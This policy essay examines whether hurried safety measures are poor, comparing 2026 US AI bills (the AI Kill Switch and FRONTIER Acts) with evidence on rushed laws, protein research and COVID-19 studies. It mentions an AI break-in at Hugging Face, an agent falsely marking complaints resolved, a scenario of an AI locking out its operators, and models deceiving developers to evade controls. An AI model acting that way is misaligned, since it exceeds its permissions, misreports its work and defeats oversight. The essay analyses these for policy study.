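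The sponsors oversold the bill unless they changed this wording before filing it. Their first statement may have been an innocent mistake, since they had only two days to compare an existing draft with OpenAI's account. But Lieu made the connection again in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 6 August 2026), where he cited unauthorised hacks by AI models as the reason to pass the bill that year.

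### Who would stop what, and when

Frazier and Klaassen criticise the kill switch proposals because it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it. Lieu and Moran did assign the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the FRONTIER Act, which other members introduced the same day, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress passed both, two departments could give the same company different orders.

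The draft is vaguer about what would justify an order. Its definition of loss of control, read literally, includes everyday faults. For example, if a company's AI agent for handling customer complaints starts marking them as resolved without answering them, it is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, which meets the definition even though the agent has done little harm. Yet the exemption for tests probably excludes the break-in at Hugging Face.

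A shutdown duty also assumes that the developer still controls the system. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, opened with a scenario in which an AI has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its operators. Bambauer and Nguyen dismissed such scenarios as science fiction that leads to bad policy. Klonick (2026) likewise argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the break-in was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

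In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine cutting off the electricity as a last resort if people lose control of an AI system. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

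Engineers have long experience with emergency shutdowns outside AI. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants, and describe how one might work at each layer of hardware and software that an AI system depends on. But this article and Colgan's paper appeared in the autumn, more than three months after the bill. Anyone who had commissioned such work in April could have used it to improve the draft.

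Lieu's best argument is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Under export law, the government could not ask Anthropic for anything milder than cutting off every foreign user. The draft suggests slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version. Officials would also consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and companies would have a right to appeal.

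Supporters also relied on two other arguments. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the bill to car brakes, which allow people to drive faster, and predicted that customers would prefer developers who could stop their agents. The sponsors cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters wanted a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll shows that the idea is popular, which could help the bill pass, but a poll of voters cannot establish whether the bill's definitions work.

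The duty to maintain a shutdown capability was therefore ready, but the emergency power was premature as drafted. A few weeks spent clarifying its definitions might have fixed much of the problem. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors spent roughly that long revising theirs.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It came out two months after Mythos and several weeks before the break-in, but parts of it were older. Sponsors often build support by including other members' bills, and this draft included bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy use of data centres (DLA Piper,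 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft centred on outside audits by "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the government would license. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* judged this system arguably stronger than the state laws, but noted that no federal agency could veto a model's release. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

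Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state laws. NetChoice, an industry group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million and that its list of incidents left out models that deceive their developers.

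Exactly seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The new text had corrected several of these faults:

- The basic duties now applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.
- Developers had to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
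- Deceiving the developer to get around its controls counted as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke deception.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally.
- The override of state law covered only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

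The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more requirements on larger companies. A developer that over three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety framework, follow it and have it audited every year. One that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, as about five companies have, must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months.

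The July texts of the two bills differ on most of the points that matter in an emergency:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing | All that train a model above 10^26 operations |
| Reportable loss of control | Pursuit of an unintended goal, outside structured testing | "Loss of control", undefined, with no exemption for tests |
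| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds for an order | An incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Highest daily fine for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million |

OpenAI would very probably have had to report the break-in under the FRONTIER Act. The lack of a definition also has a drawback, since a company might have to report a model that escaped a test environment and did nothing else. An emergency order requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so the break-in alone would probably not have justified one. The government's fears about Anthropic's models in June might have justified one. The FRONTIER Act therefore fits both events better than the bill whose sponsors said it addressed them.

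### What the rewrite lost or left unfinished

The sponsors dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the new bill as an update of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, so the protections may have been cut along with everything else that belonged to other departments. As a result, the FRONTIER Act sets up a confidential channel through which anyone can report an incident, but it would not stop a company from dismissing an employee who used it.

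Another fault is that officials may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although the bill requires them to take account of more efficient training, which is normally a reason to lower a threshold. The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the only money it provides for the office is fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

The hardest problem is that the verification organisations would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and the feared catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, which makes the expected loss $100 billion, but fails if the chance is 3 per cent, which makes it $300 billion. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely enough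 to tell these cases apart. METR's reviewers could offer only a best guess about Anthropic's models, and California's first bill had the same problem with its ban on unreasonable risk.

This part of Obernolte and Trahan's bill is premature in that the methods it relies on do not exist yet, but it at least allows for the missing expertise. Each organisation would have to propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the government first licensed an organisation with room for a client, so if no competent organisation appeared, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many organisations there were and whether they were independent of the industry.

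Trahan's office published a collection of praise for the bill, and several of the people it quoted also mentioned flaws, which is unusual in a politician's press release. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but thought it would be hard to pass. Anton Leicht, who believed that advocates' push for binding rules in 2023 came too early, now found the bill "actually worth going for". He liked the idea of building up outside evaluation quickly so that the government would not depend on improvised executive action.

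Obernolte promised more than his supporters did, saying that the legislation "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A law built on disclosure and audits can make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody had evidence that it would prevent one.

### The dispute over state laws

Supporters of a federal override wanted one national standard, which would be easier for companies to follow than a patchwork of state rules. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override from the draft. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they warned it would restrict what legislators could do while AI was advancing quickly. Some people in Massachusetts, Trahan's own state,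 feared for its data privacy laws.

Even the narrower July version would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, supported the bill but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. That condition was reasonable because large developers would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year after the bill became law, so overriding state laws immediately could leave a period with neither set of rules in force.

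The dispute matters because overriding state rules makes mistakes in hurried federal legislation more harmful. A weak federal law that leaves state rules in place keeps the country about as safe as before, but one that also cancels stronger state rules may leave it worse off than if Congress had done nothing. Officials would then have no working alternative to compare the federal law with.

Opinion moved against the override during the autumn. In a letter of 16 September (ARI 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied organisations asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. Their claim that advanced AI plainly posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity" went beyond what the summer's break-ins had shown, but their demand for compulsory independent audits did not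 depend on that claim.

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place, sets no binding federal safety standards and still relies on independent verification. Obernolte had not formally joined the bill by 4 December, although Trahan said they were still talking. It is unclear whether the change on state laws lost her his support. By then Democrats had won control of the next Congress, which gave her less reason to offer Republicans an override of state laws in exchange for their votes.

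### OpenAI and "policy perfection"

In an article published on 9 September, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to act before it adjourned and called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". He wrote that no first step would be perfect, but "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one". OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting, which would become stricter as models became more capable.

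OpenAI had opposed California's first bill in 2024, and in 2025 Altman warned senators against requiring government approval before release. Lehane admitted that the company was now backing some state bills it had previously declined to endorse, and said the reason was the recent jump in AI's abilities. That may well be sincere, but OpenAI also had an interest in getting a moderate law passed quickly. Its own models had caused the incident that alarmed Congress, and Lehane argued that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. Half of the public favoured a pause, so companies could also expect harsher proposals if they waited.

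He asked that the rules apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. The burden would fall on OpenAI and its closest rivals, but they could afford to comply and already did much of what the state laws required.

OpenAI's own proposal was vague where it would have constrained the company most. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) published comments on the blueprint for the democratic governance of frontier AI, the plan that Lehane recommends. The institute observed that checks before release would be effective only if the government's testing centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The blueprint assumed that a new industry of private assessors would appear, although the government might examine the five or so companies faster and more independently. It also stated liability for severe harm only as a principle, with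 no standard that a court could apply.

Lehane's preference for action over perfection makes sense for incident reporting, which needs a clear definition and an office to receive the reports. It is less suited to deciding which models are safe enough, because that requires a method of measurement that does not yet exist and that Congress cannot create by voting quickly.

Moving quickly can also mean settling for too little. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make blocking a dangerous model harder than under existing law. He feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. This is also a serious objection to Lehane's argument, because a first step needs Congress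 to follow it with another, and Congress rarely returns soon to a subject it believes it has dealt with.

### Switches, bans and licences

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a kill switch bill on 16 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pausing the development of advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders to hold a vote on their safety bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

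The range of these proposals fits the garbage can model. The same events had alarmed everyone, but members proposed an off switch, a ban or a new regulator, depending partly on what they already favoured. A ban is the least technically developed of these, because officials enforcing it would need an agreed way to recognise superintelligence before a company had built it, and evaluators still struggle to describe existing models.

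By early December, two more detailed proposals had followed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Licensing was premature in 2023 because there were no public standards. Officials now have some experience of holding models back, but they still lack those standards.

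The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government safety standards before a company released them or used them internally. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people, a rule that would plainly have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The government's testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grew, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

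Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. But the testing centre would need time to hire evaluators, write standards and find a way to measure the growth of a model's abilities, since there is no agreed method. It makes sense for the emergency power to come first and the detailed rules later, provided that Congress defines an emergency better than the AI Kill Switch Act did.

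### What Congress had passed

By 4 December Congress had not passed any of these bills. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. In the same week, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills to move. Any bills that Congress has not passed when the session ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

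The executive branch moved faster. In the first week of December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The FRONTIER Act would have given large developers at least a year to do the same.

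## What has been measured about urgency and quality

Estimating how often urgency leads to poor measures requires comparing many hurried decisions with many unhurried ones. Researchers have done this mainly for laws and scientific papers. Nobody seems to have scored a large set of safety proposals from before and after shocks, so the evidence about safety proposals is indirect.

One study of American property law comes fairly close to measuring how urgency affects quality. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled, in Kelo v. City of New London, that a city could take private homes to make way for economic development, but left states free to forbid this. After a public outcry, 37 states passed new laws. Lopez, in *Pass a Law, Any Law, Fast!*, judged that 14 of them gave owners only weak protection. A stronger backlash made a state more likely to pass some law, but not more likely to pass a meaningful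 one. Voters can easily see that a legislature has acted, but finding out whether the law restricts anything takes much more effort.

### Why politicians might pass bad laws

*From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) models this difficulty mathematically. The title contrasts the orderly bureaucracy that the sociologist Max Weber described with the baffling one in Franz Kafka's novels.

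In the model, each politician has one reform to offer and knows whether it is good. A competent politician has a good one with probability p, and an incompetent politician never does. Voters see who passes a reform but can judge it only after it takes effect. Every politician wants to look competent when the parliamentary term ends. Competent politicians pass a reform only if it is good. An incompetent politician has to gamble, because passing a bad reform makes her look like her competent colleagues until it takes effect and exposes her.

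Her decision depends mainly on η, the chance that officials will implement the reform before the term ends. If η is high enough, incompetent politicians pass nothing. Otherwise each passes her bad reform with probability

σ = p − p(1 − p)η / [(1 − π)(1 − pη)]

where π is the share of politicians who are competent.

Suppose that half of all politicians are competent and that 60 per cent of those have a good reform. If officials implement 80 per cent of reforms within the term, incompetent politicians pass nothing for fear of exposure. If officials implement only 20 per cent, an incompetent politician passes a bad reform 49 per cent of the time. Voters then put the chance that a politician is competent at 55 per cent if she passed a reform that has not been implemented, and at 44 per cent if she passed nothing. An incompetent politician who passes a reform has an 80 per cent chance of getting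 the higher rating and a 20 per cent chance of being exposed, which reduces her rating to zero. Her average rating is therefore 44 per cent, the same as if she had passed nothing.

A crisis can raise p, because people come to believe that the country needs reform and that capable politicians have something to offer. Doing nothing then looks worse. With the same share of competent politicians and a 50 per cent chance of implementation, raising p from 60 to 80 per cent increases the probability of a bad reform from 26 to 53 per cent.

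The damage can also outlast the crisis. Reforms pile up faster than officials can carry them out, and beyond a certain backlog the whole bureaucracy slows down. Politicians then risk even less by passing bad reforms, which adds to the backlog. A brief surge of lawmaking can permanently turn an efficient, Weberian bureaucracy into a slow, Kafkaesque one. Shorter parliamentary terms can have the same effect, and so can a short-lived government of able technocrats that passes too many good reforms at once.

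This gives politicians a motive that the garbage can model leaves vague. They may know that a measure is poor and pass it anyway because nobody else will find out in time.

### Seventy years of Italian laws

Gratton and colleagues tested the idea on Italy, where the end of the Cold War broke up a party system that the Christian Democrats had dominated since 1948. Governments became less stable, and several parliaments ended after only two years. Gratton and colleagues studied 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016 and dated the unstable period from the parliament elected in 1987. They measured quality using four warning signs from manuals on how to draft laws.

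| | Stable period | Unstable period |
|---|---|---|
| Words of new law per quarter | 261,000 | 475,000 |
| Average sentence length (characters) | 198 | 241 |
| Gerunds per 1,000 words | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| Laws with a preamble | 37% | 68% |
| References to other laws per 1,000 words | 6.2 | 11.7 |

Gerunds matter because in Italian they tend to hide who must do what. The preambles list earlier laws that a reader needs to know first. Germany also went through the end of the Cold War and the creation of the European single market, but its politics stayed stable, and its laws show no comparable change.

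A second test compared individual members of parliament. Gratton and colleagues classed members as less competent if their earnings were low after adjusting for characteristics such as age. In the parliaments that ended early, this group introduced 18 per cent more bills and passed 30 per cent more laws relative to their colleagues, and its members were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to win re-election. Introducing a bill also brought publicity, as members' names appeared more often on the front page of the newspaper Corriere della Sera on the day parliament first discussed their bills.

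These results fit the model well, but its two main variables, the quality of laws and the ability of politicians, are hard to measure. Clear sentences make a law easier to apply but don't guarantee that it is useful. Earnings are a doubtful guide to political ability, since a good teacher may earn less than a mediocre lawyer. The study also covers decades of instability rather than a few urgent weeks. Its closest example of an emergency is an anecdote about the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake in the city of L'Aquila. Within four years, according to a newspaper count, officials and legislators had issued five special laws, 73 prime ministerial decrees and 720 municipal regulations, and the confusion had delayed rebuilding.

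Claudio Michelacci, one of the four economists, told the American Economic Association that politicians across Western democracies now behave as if they were always campaigning. Even if he is right, Germany's record suggests that constant campaigning does not affect laws in every country.

### Whether hurried laws last

Other researchers have measured how soon legislators amend a law, on the theory that a badly prepared law needs amending sooner. In *The Quality of Hungarian Legislation 1998-2012*, Czibik and Tóth (2014) found that the average time from introducing a bill to publishing the law fell to 41 days after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, from between 56 and 84 under earlier governments. Parliament amended 26 per cent of the laws of 2011 and 22 per cent of those of 2012 within a year, compared with between 4 and 10 per cent of laws from mid-2006 to 2009. Individual members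 of parliament also introduced more bills, which let the government skip the usual consultation.

Czibik and Tóth present these figures as preliminary and descriptive. Orbán's government had a two-thirds majority and was rewriting much of the legal system, including the constitution, so many laws would have needed adjusting even if parliament had debated them longer.

A comparison from Ukraine has the same problem. *Legislation At the Tank's Point*, by the Ukrainian think tank ALI, examined the 51 laws that parliament adopted in March 2022, the first full month of Russia's invasion. Only 17 remained unchanged 18 months later, compared with 22 of 27 laws from March 2021. The war kept changing what the country needed, so much of the rewriting was probably unavoidable. But some mistakes clearly came from haste. One law amended a baby food act that had been invalid for almost six months, and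 another replaced words that did not appear in the text it was correcting.

A larger study found no sign that longer debate makes laws last longer. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, followed more than 2,500 laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and Britain between 2006 and 2012. They controlled for country, changes of government, economic growth and the length of each law. Doubling a law's time in parliament was associated with a rate of first amendment about 7 per cent higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Contested bills take longer to pass, and their opponents may return to them later.

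Impact assessments, which are formal estimates of a proposed law's effects, made much more difference. Laws with a published assessment had a 32 to 42 per cent lower rate of first amendment. But officials do not choose at random which laws to assess, and they may mainly choose the ones they have prepared well anyway. The share of observations with a published assessment also ranged from 2.5 per cent in Hungary to 48 per cent in Britain.

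Speed made no clear difference in Hungary either. Among 738 laws that parliament passed between 1990 and 2014 and amended before the next election, those adopted quickly did not need significantly more amendments than the others. This comparison leaves out laws that parliament never amended, so it cannot show whether haste makes a first amendment more likely.

Time in a legislature is also a poor measure of how long people have worked on a proposal. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks, but officials had drafted some of its provisions years earlier. An amendment may also be a sign of good design, for example when a review clause makes legislators look at new evidence.

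### Deadlines for rules and medicines

American agencies sometimes issue an "interim final" rule, which takes effect without a prior public proposal and comment period. The Mercatus Center, a research institute generally critical of regulation, examined eight such rules on health insurance from 2010 and seven on homeland security from 2003 to 2007. It found their economic analyses seriously incomplete by the agencies' own normal standards. The health analyses put no money value on the benefits and often overestimated how many people would gain. Fifteen rules are a small sample, and a rule with a poor analysis may still be good. But exaggerating the number of beneficiaries oversells a rule, and outside comments might have corrected the error.

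Researchers have also argued for years about whether deadlines make medicines less safe. Congress set deadlines for the FDA to decide on new drugs. In 2008, Harvard researchers reported that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later than drugs approved with time to spare. CTV News reported at the time that the FDA responded with its own statistics. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used more data, found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and again linked those approvals to later problems. FDA economists disputed the analysis in a published comment, *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli).

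Even if the link is real, it has two possible explanations. Reviewers may approve doubtful drugs too readily as time runs out, or doubtful drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. An agency would need to relax its deadlines only in the first case.

### The race to publish protein structures

Measurements are cleaner in science than in legislation. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how much fine detail it shows.

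A scientist working out the structure of a promising protein must decide when to stop improving it and publish. More work makes the result better, but it also gives a rival more time to publish first and take most of the credit. Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would rush the most important proteins because those attract the most rivals. They found that structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

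Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins get poorer structures because they are harder to work on. They looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on being first, mainly at large consortia set up to map many structures. In that group, the link between a protein's potential and a rushed, poorer structure was weaker, which suggests that competition causes much of the link. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

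Some haste may still be worthwhile, because a rough structure of an important protein can help other laboratories a year before a better one arrives. Biologists can also see from the archive how rough the structure is, but legislators are seldom told how rough a proposal is.

### COVID-19 papers

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a sudden demand for research in early 2020. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung and colleagues, 2021) matched 539 papers on the disease with papers of the same design that the same journals had published a year earlier. Journals took a median of 13 days to accept the COVID-19 papers, compared with 110 days for the others. The COVID-19 papers scored lower for methodological quality in each main type of study. On a nine-point scale, COVID-19 studies that followed groups of patients averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 for the earlier studies. Among studies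 of diagnostic tests, 23 per cent of the COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 45 per cent of the earlier ones.

The most prestigious journals showed a similar gap. *Following the science?* covered research published in four of them up to May 2020. It rated 33 per cent of the COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, against 73 per cent of papers on other subjects from the same months. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also found that COVID-19 papers in leading medical journals were of lower quality early in the pandemic.

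Haste may not be the only reason the COVID-19 studies were weaker. Doctors facing a new disease begin by describing the few patients they have, and such studies are weaker than those possible for a familiar illness. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* criticises Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for this kind of difference. It compares clinical trial designs and concludes that those for COVID-19 might be no worse than usual and were better in some respects. Both findings can be true, because only six of the 1,078 papers in Jung and colleagues' comparison were randomised trials.

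Trials of COVID-19 treatments were no worse than usual, but most were still inadequate. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reviewed 2,895 trial arms (groups of patients receiving a particular treatment) that researchers had registered for COVID-19 by late 2020. Only about 5 per cent belonged to trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a usable answer. Most of the others could not have shown whether a drug worked, even if they had gone to plan.

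The results for prediction models were as poor. Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review in the BMJ of models meant to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how patients would fare. The first version, in April 2020, covered 31 models, all of which they rated at high risk of bias. By the last update, they had assessed 606 prognostic models or tests of such models, rating 29 at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk. The most common fault was too small a sample. More time had not solved the problem, perhaps because researchers could still easily publish flawed models.

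In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed machine-learning systems that looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays and scans. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, examined 62 in detail after screening, and judged none of the systems fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of young children as examples of patients without COVID-19 and X-rays of adults as examples of patients with it, so a system could score well by recognising children. Many of these tools were premature and also oversold, because their published accuracy depended on such shortcuts.

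A bad paper can also mislead officials directly. On 22 May 2020 the Lancet published a study, supposedly based on the records of 96,000 hospital patients, that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. WHO suspended part of its own trial within days. Three of the four authors retracted the study on 4 June because the company that had supplied the records would not let independent reviewers see them.

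### The RECOVERY trial

Some research in the same months was both fast and reliable. On 10 March 2020, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford drafted the plan for RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for hospital patients. The first patient joined nine days later, and within two months the trial had enrolled more than 10,000.

Much of what made this possible was already in place. The National Health Service had research nurses in hospitals throughout the country and central records that showed whether a patient had died. After the 2009 flu pandemic, the government's research institute had paid scientists to design several studies, get them approved and keep them on hold. One of these, led by Wei Shen Lim, would have tested a low dose of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, in patients with pandemic flu. Lim joined the RECOVERY team, and dexamethasone was among the first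 drugs it tested. Lim's flu study was a pre-positioned proposal, in the terms used for the policy cases.

Horby and Landray saved time by simplifying everything except the randomised comparison. Doctors filled in a short online form, and a computer assigned each patient at random. Staff used no placebo and collected little information beyond what they needed. Britain's chief medical officers wrote to hospitals urging doctors to enrol patients instead of trying unproven drugs outside a trial.

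The trial reported its dexamethasone results on 16 June, 98 days after the first draft of its plan. The results compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who received only usual care.

| Breathing support on joining the trial | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
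| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Among patients on ventilators, dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight people treated. It showed no benefit for patients who didn't need oxygen and may have harmed them, though that difference could be due to chance. Experts had disagreed about steroids, and the WHO was advising against their routine use. Hurried advice to give dexamethasone to everyone or to no one would have been wrong, and a trial of a few hundred people could not have shown which patients it helped.

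RECOVERY was equally useful on hydroxychloroquine. The FDA had authorised emergency use of the drug on 28 March, on very weak evidence. On 5 June, RECOVERY's investigators announced that the drug did not save lives. Of the patients who received it, 27 per cent died, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June.

### Reviews done in a hurry

Officials who need advice within weeks usually cannot wait for a new trial, but they can ask what existing studies show. A full systematic review, which searches for all relevant research and appraises it, often takes more than a year. A rapid review skips or shortens some steps, for example by searching fewer databases.

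In 2018 Barbara Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues tested whether abbreviated literature searches change the conclusions of reviews. They repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 abbreviated ways and recalculated the results whenever a shorter search missed a study. Cochrane authors then judged whether their conclusions would have changed. If any loss of certainty counted as a change, none of the shorter searches could be relied on to keep changed conclusions within 10 per cent of reviews. If people could accept less certainty, it was good enough to search one database plus either a second database or the reference lists of the studies found. This reversed the conclusion, or made one impossible, in about 2 per cent of reviews, and the true figure was unlikely to exceed 9 per cent.

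Gernot Wagner and colleagues surveyed 325 people who make health decisions or write clinical guidelines. The typical respondent said they would accept up to a 10 per cent chance that a rapid review gave the wrong answer. But the survey covered ordinary choices about treatment, prevention and screening, and respondents might want more certainty before vaccinating a whole country.

Having only one person screen study summaries is one of the riskier shortcuts in a quick review. In a randomised experiment by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues, single screeners missed 13 per cent of the relevant studies, while two people working independently missed 3 per cent. Adding a second reader is an inexpensive way to miss fewer studies.

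None of this helps if the published evidence is misleading or incomplete, as it was for Cochrane's 2006 review of Tamiflu. A rapid review done in April 2020 would have had to rely on the papers that Jung and colleagues later scored.

### From papers and laws to safety proposals

The incentives in these studies apply to safety proposals better than the figures do. Italian politicians gained by acting before anyone could judge the results, and protein scientists gained by publishing before their rivals. Advocates of a safety measure have a similar incentive to hurry when they fear that a policy window will close. The temptation to rush should be greatest when a measure's failure takes years to show, because the politicians who passed it may have left office by then. Examples include the bulk collection of telephone records and rules meant to prevent a rare AI disaster.

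The figures for sentence length and number of amendments are poor indicators of whether a licensing scheme has usable standards. Drafting still matters, as the exemption for tests in the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act showed.

The medical findings apply most directly when a proposal relies on new research. The first papers published after a shock are likely to be weaker than usual, so a safety measure that depends on them deserves more doubt than one based on older work. Roberts and colleagues' findings give particular reason for caution about AI evaluations, because a system can pass a test for reasons unrelated to the ability its developers meant to measure.

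The RECOVERY trial is harder to copy. It had thousands of patients and a clear outcome within 28 days, but nobody can randomly assign AI developers to different laws and measure the effect on catastrophes a month later. Researchers can still run trials on parts of a proposal, such as whether a company can shut down a model within an hour, or whether two auditors reach the same verdict on the same safety framework. A rapid review would help less, because few studies of these questions exist yet.

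## How advisers can weigh readiness against timeliness

When a policy window opens, an adviser with a half-finished proposal has to decide how much longer to work on it. Offering it immediately may produce a bad law, but the window may close before the proposal is finished. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the two risks trade off.

### A model of the best delay

Suppose that the window closes at a constant rate of L per month, so the chance that it is still open after t months is e^(−Lt). After t months of work, the proposal is sound with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of the work. If the window is still open when the adviser makes her proposal, legislators pass it. A sound law is worth B and an unsound one costs H. If the window has closed, nothing changes. The expected value of proposing after t months is then

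e^(−Lt) [B − (B + H)e^(−kt)]

and the delay that gives the highest value is

t = ln[(L + k)(B + H) / (LB)] / k

Suppose L is 0.25, so windows last four months on average, k is 0.5, and B and H are both 1. An immediate proposal is certain to be unsound and has an expected value of −1. After 1.4 months, the proposal has a 50% chance of being sound, so its expected value is zero. Waiting 3.6 months gives the highest expected value, but this is only 0.27, partly because the window has probably closed by then. The table compares this with three other situations.

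| Situation | Best delay (months) | Chance the window is still open | Chance the proposal is sound | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 3.6 | 41% | 83% | 0.27 |
| Six months of earlier work | 0 | 100% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Review clause cuts H to 0.2 | 2.6 | 53% | 72% | 0.35 |
| Bad rival, costing 0.5, passes if the window closes first | 2.8 | 50% | 75% | 0.00 |

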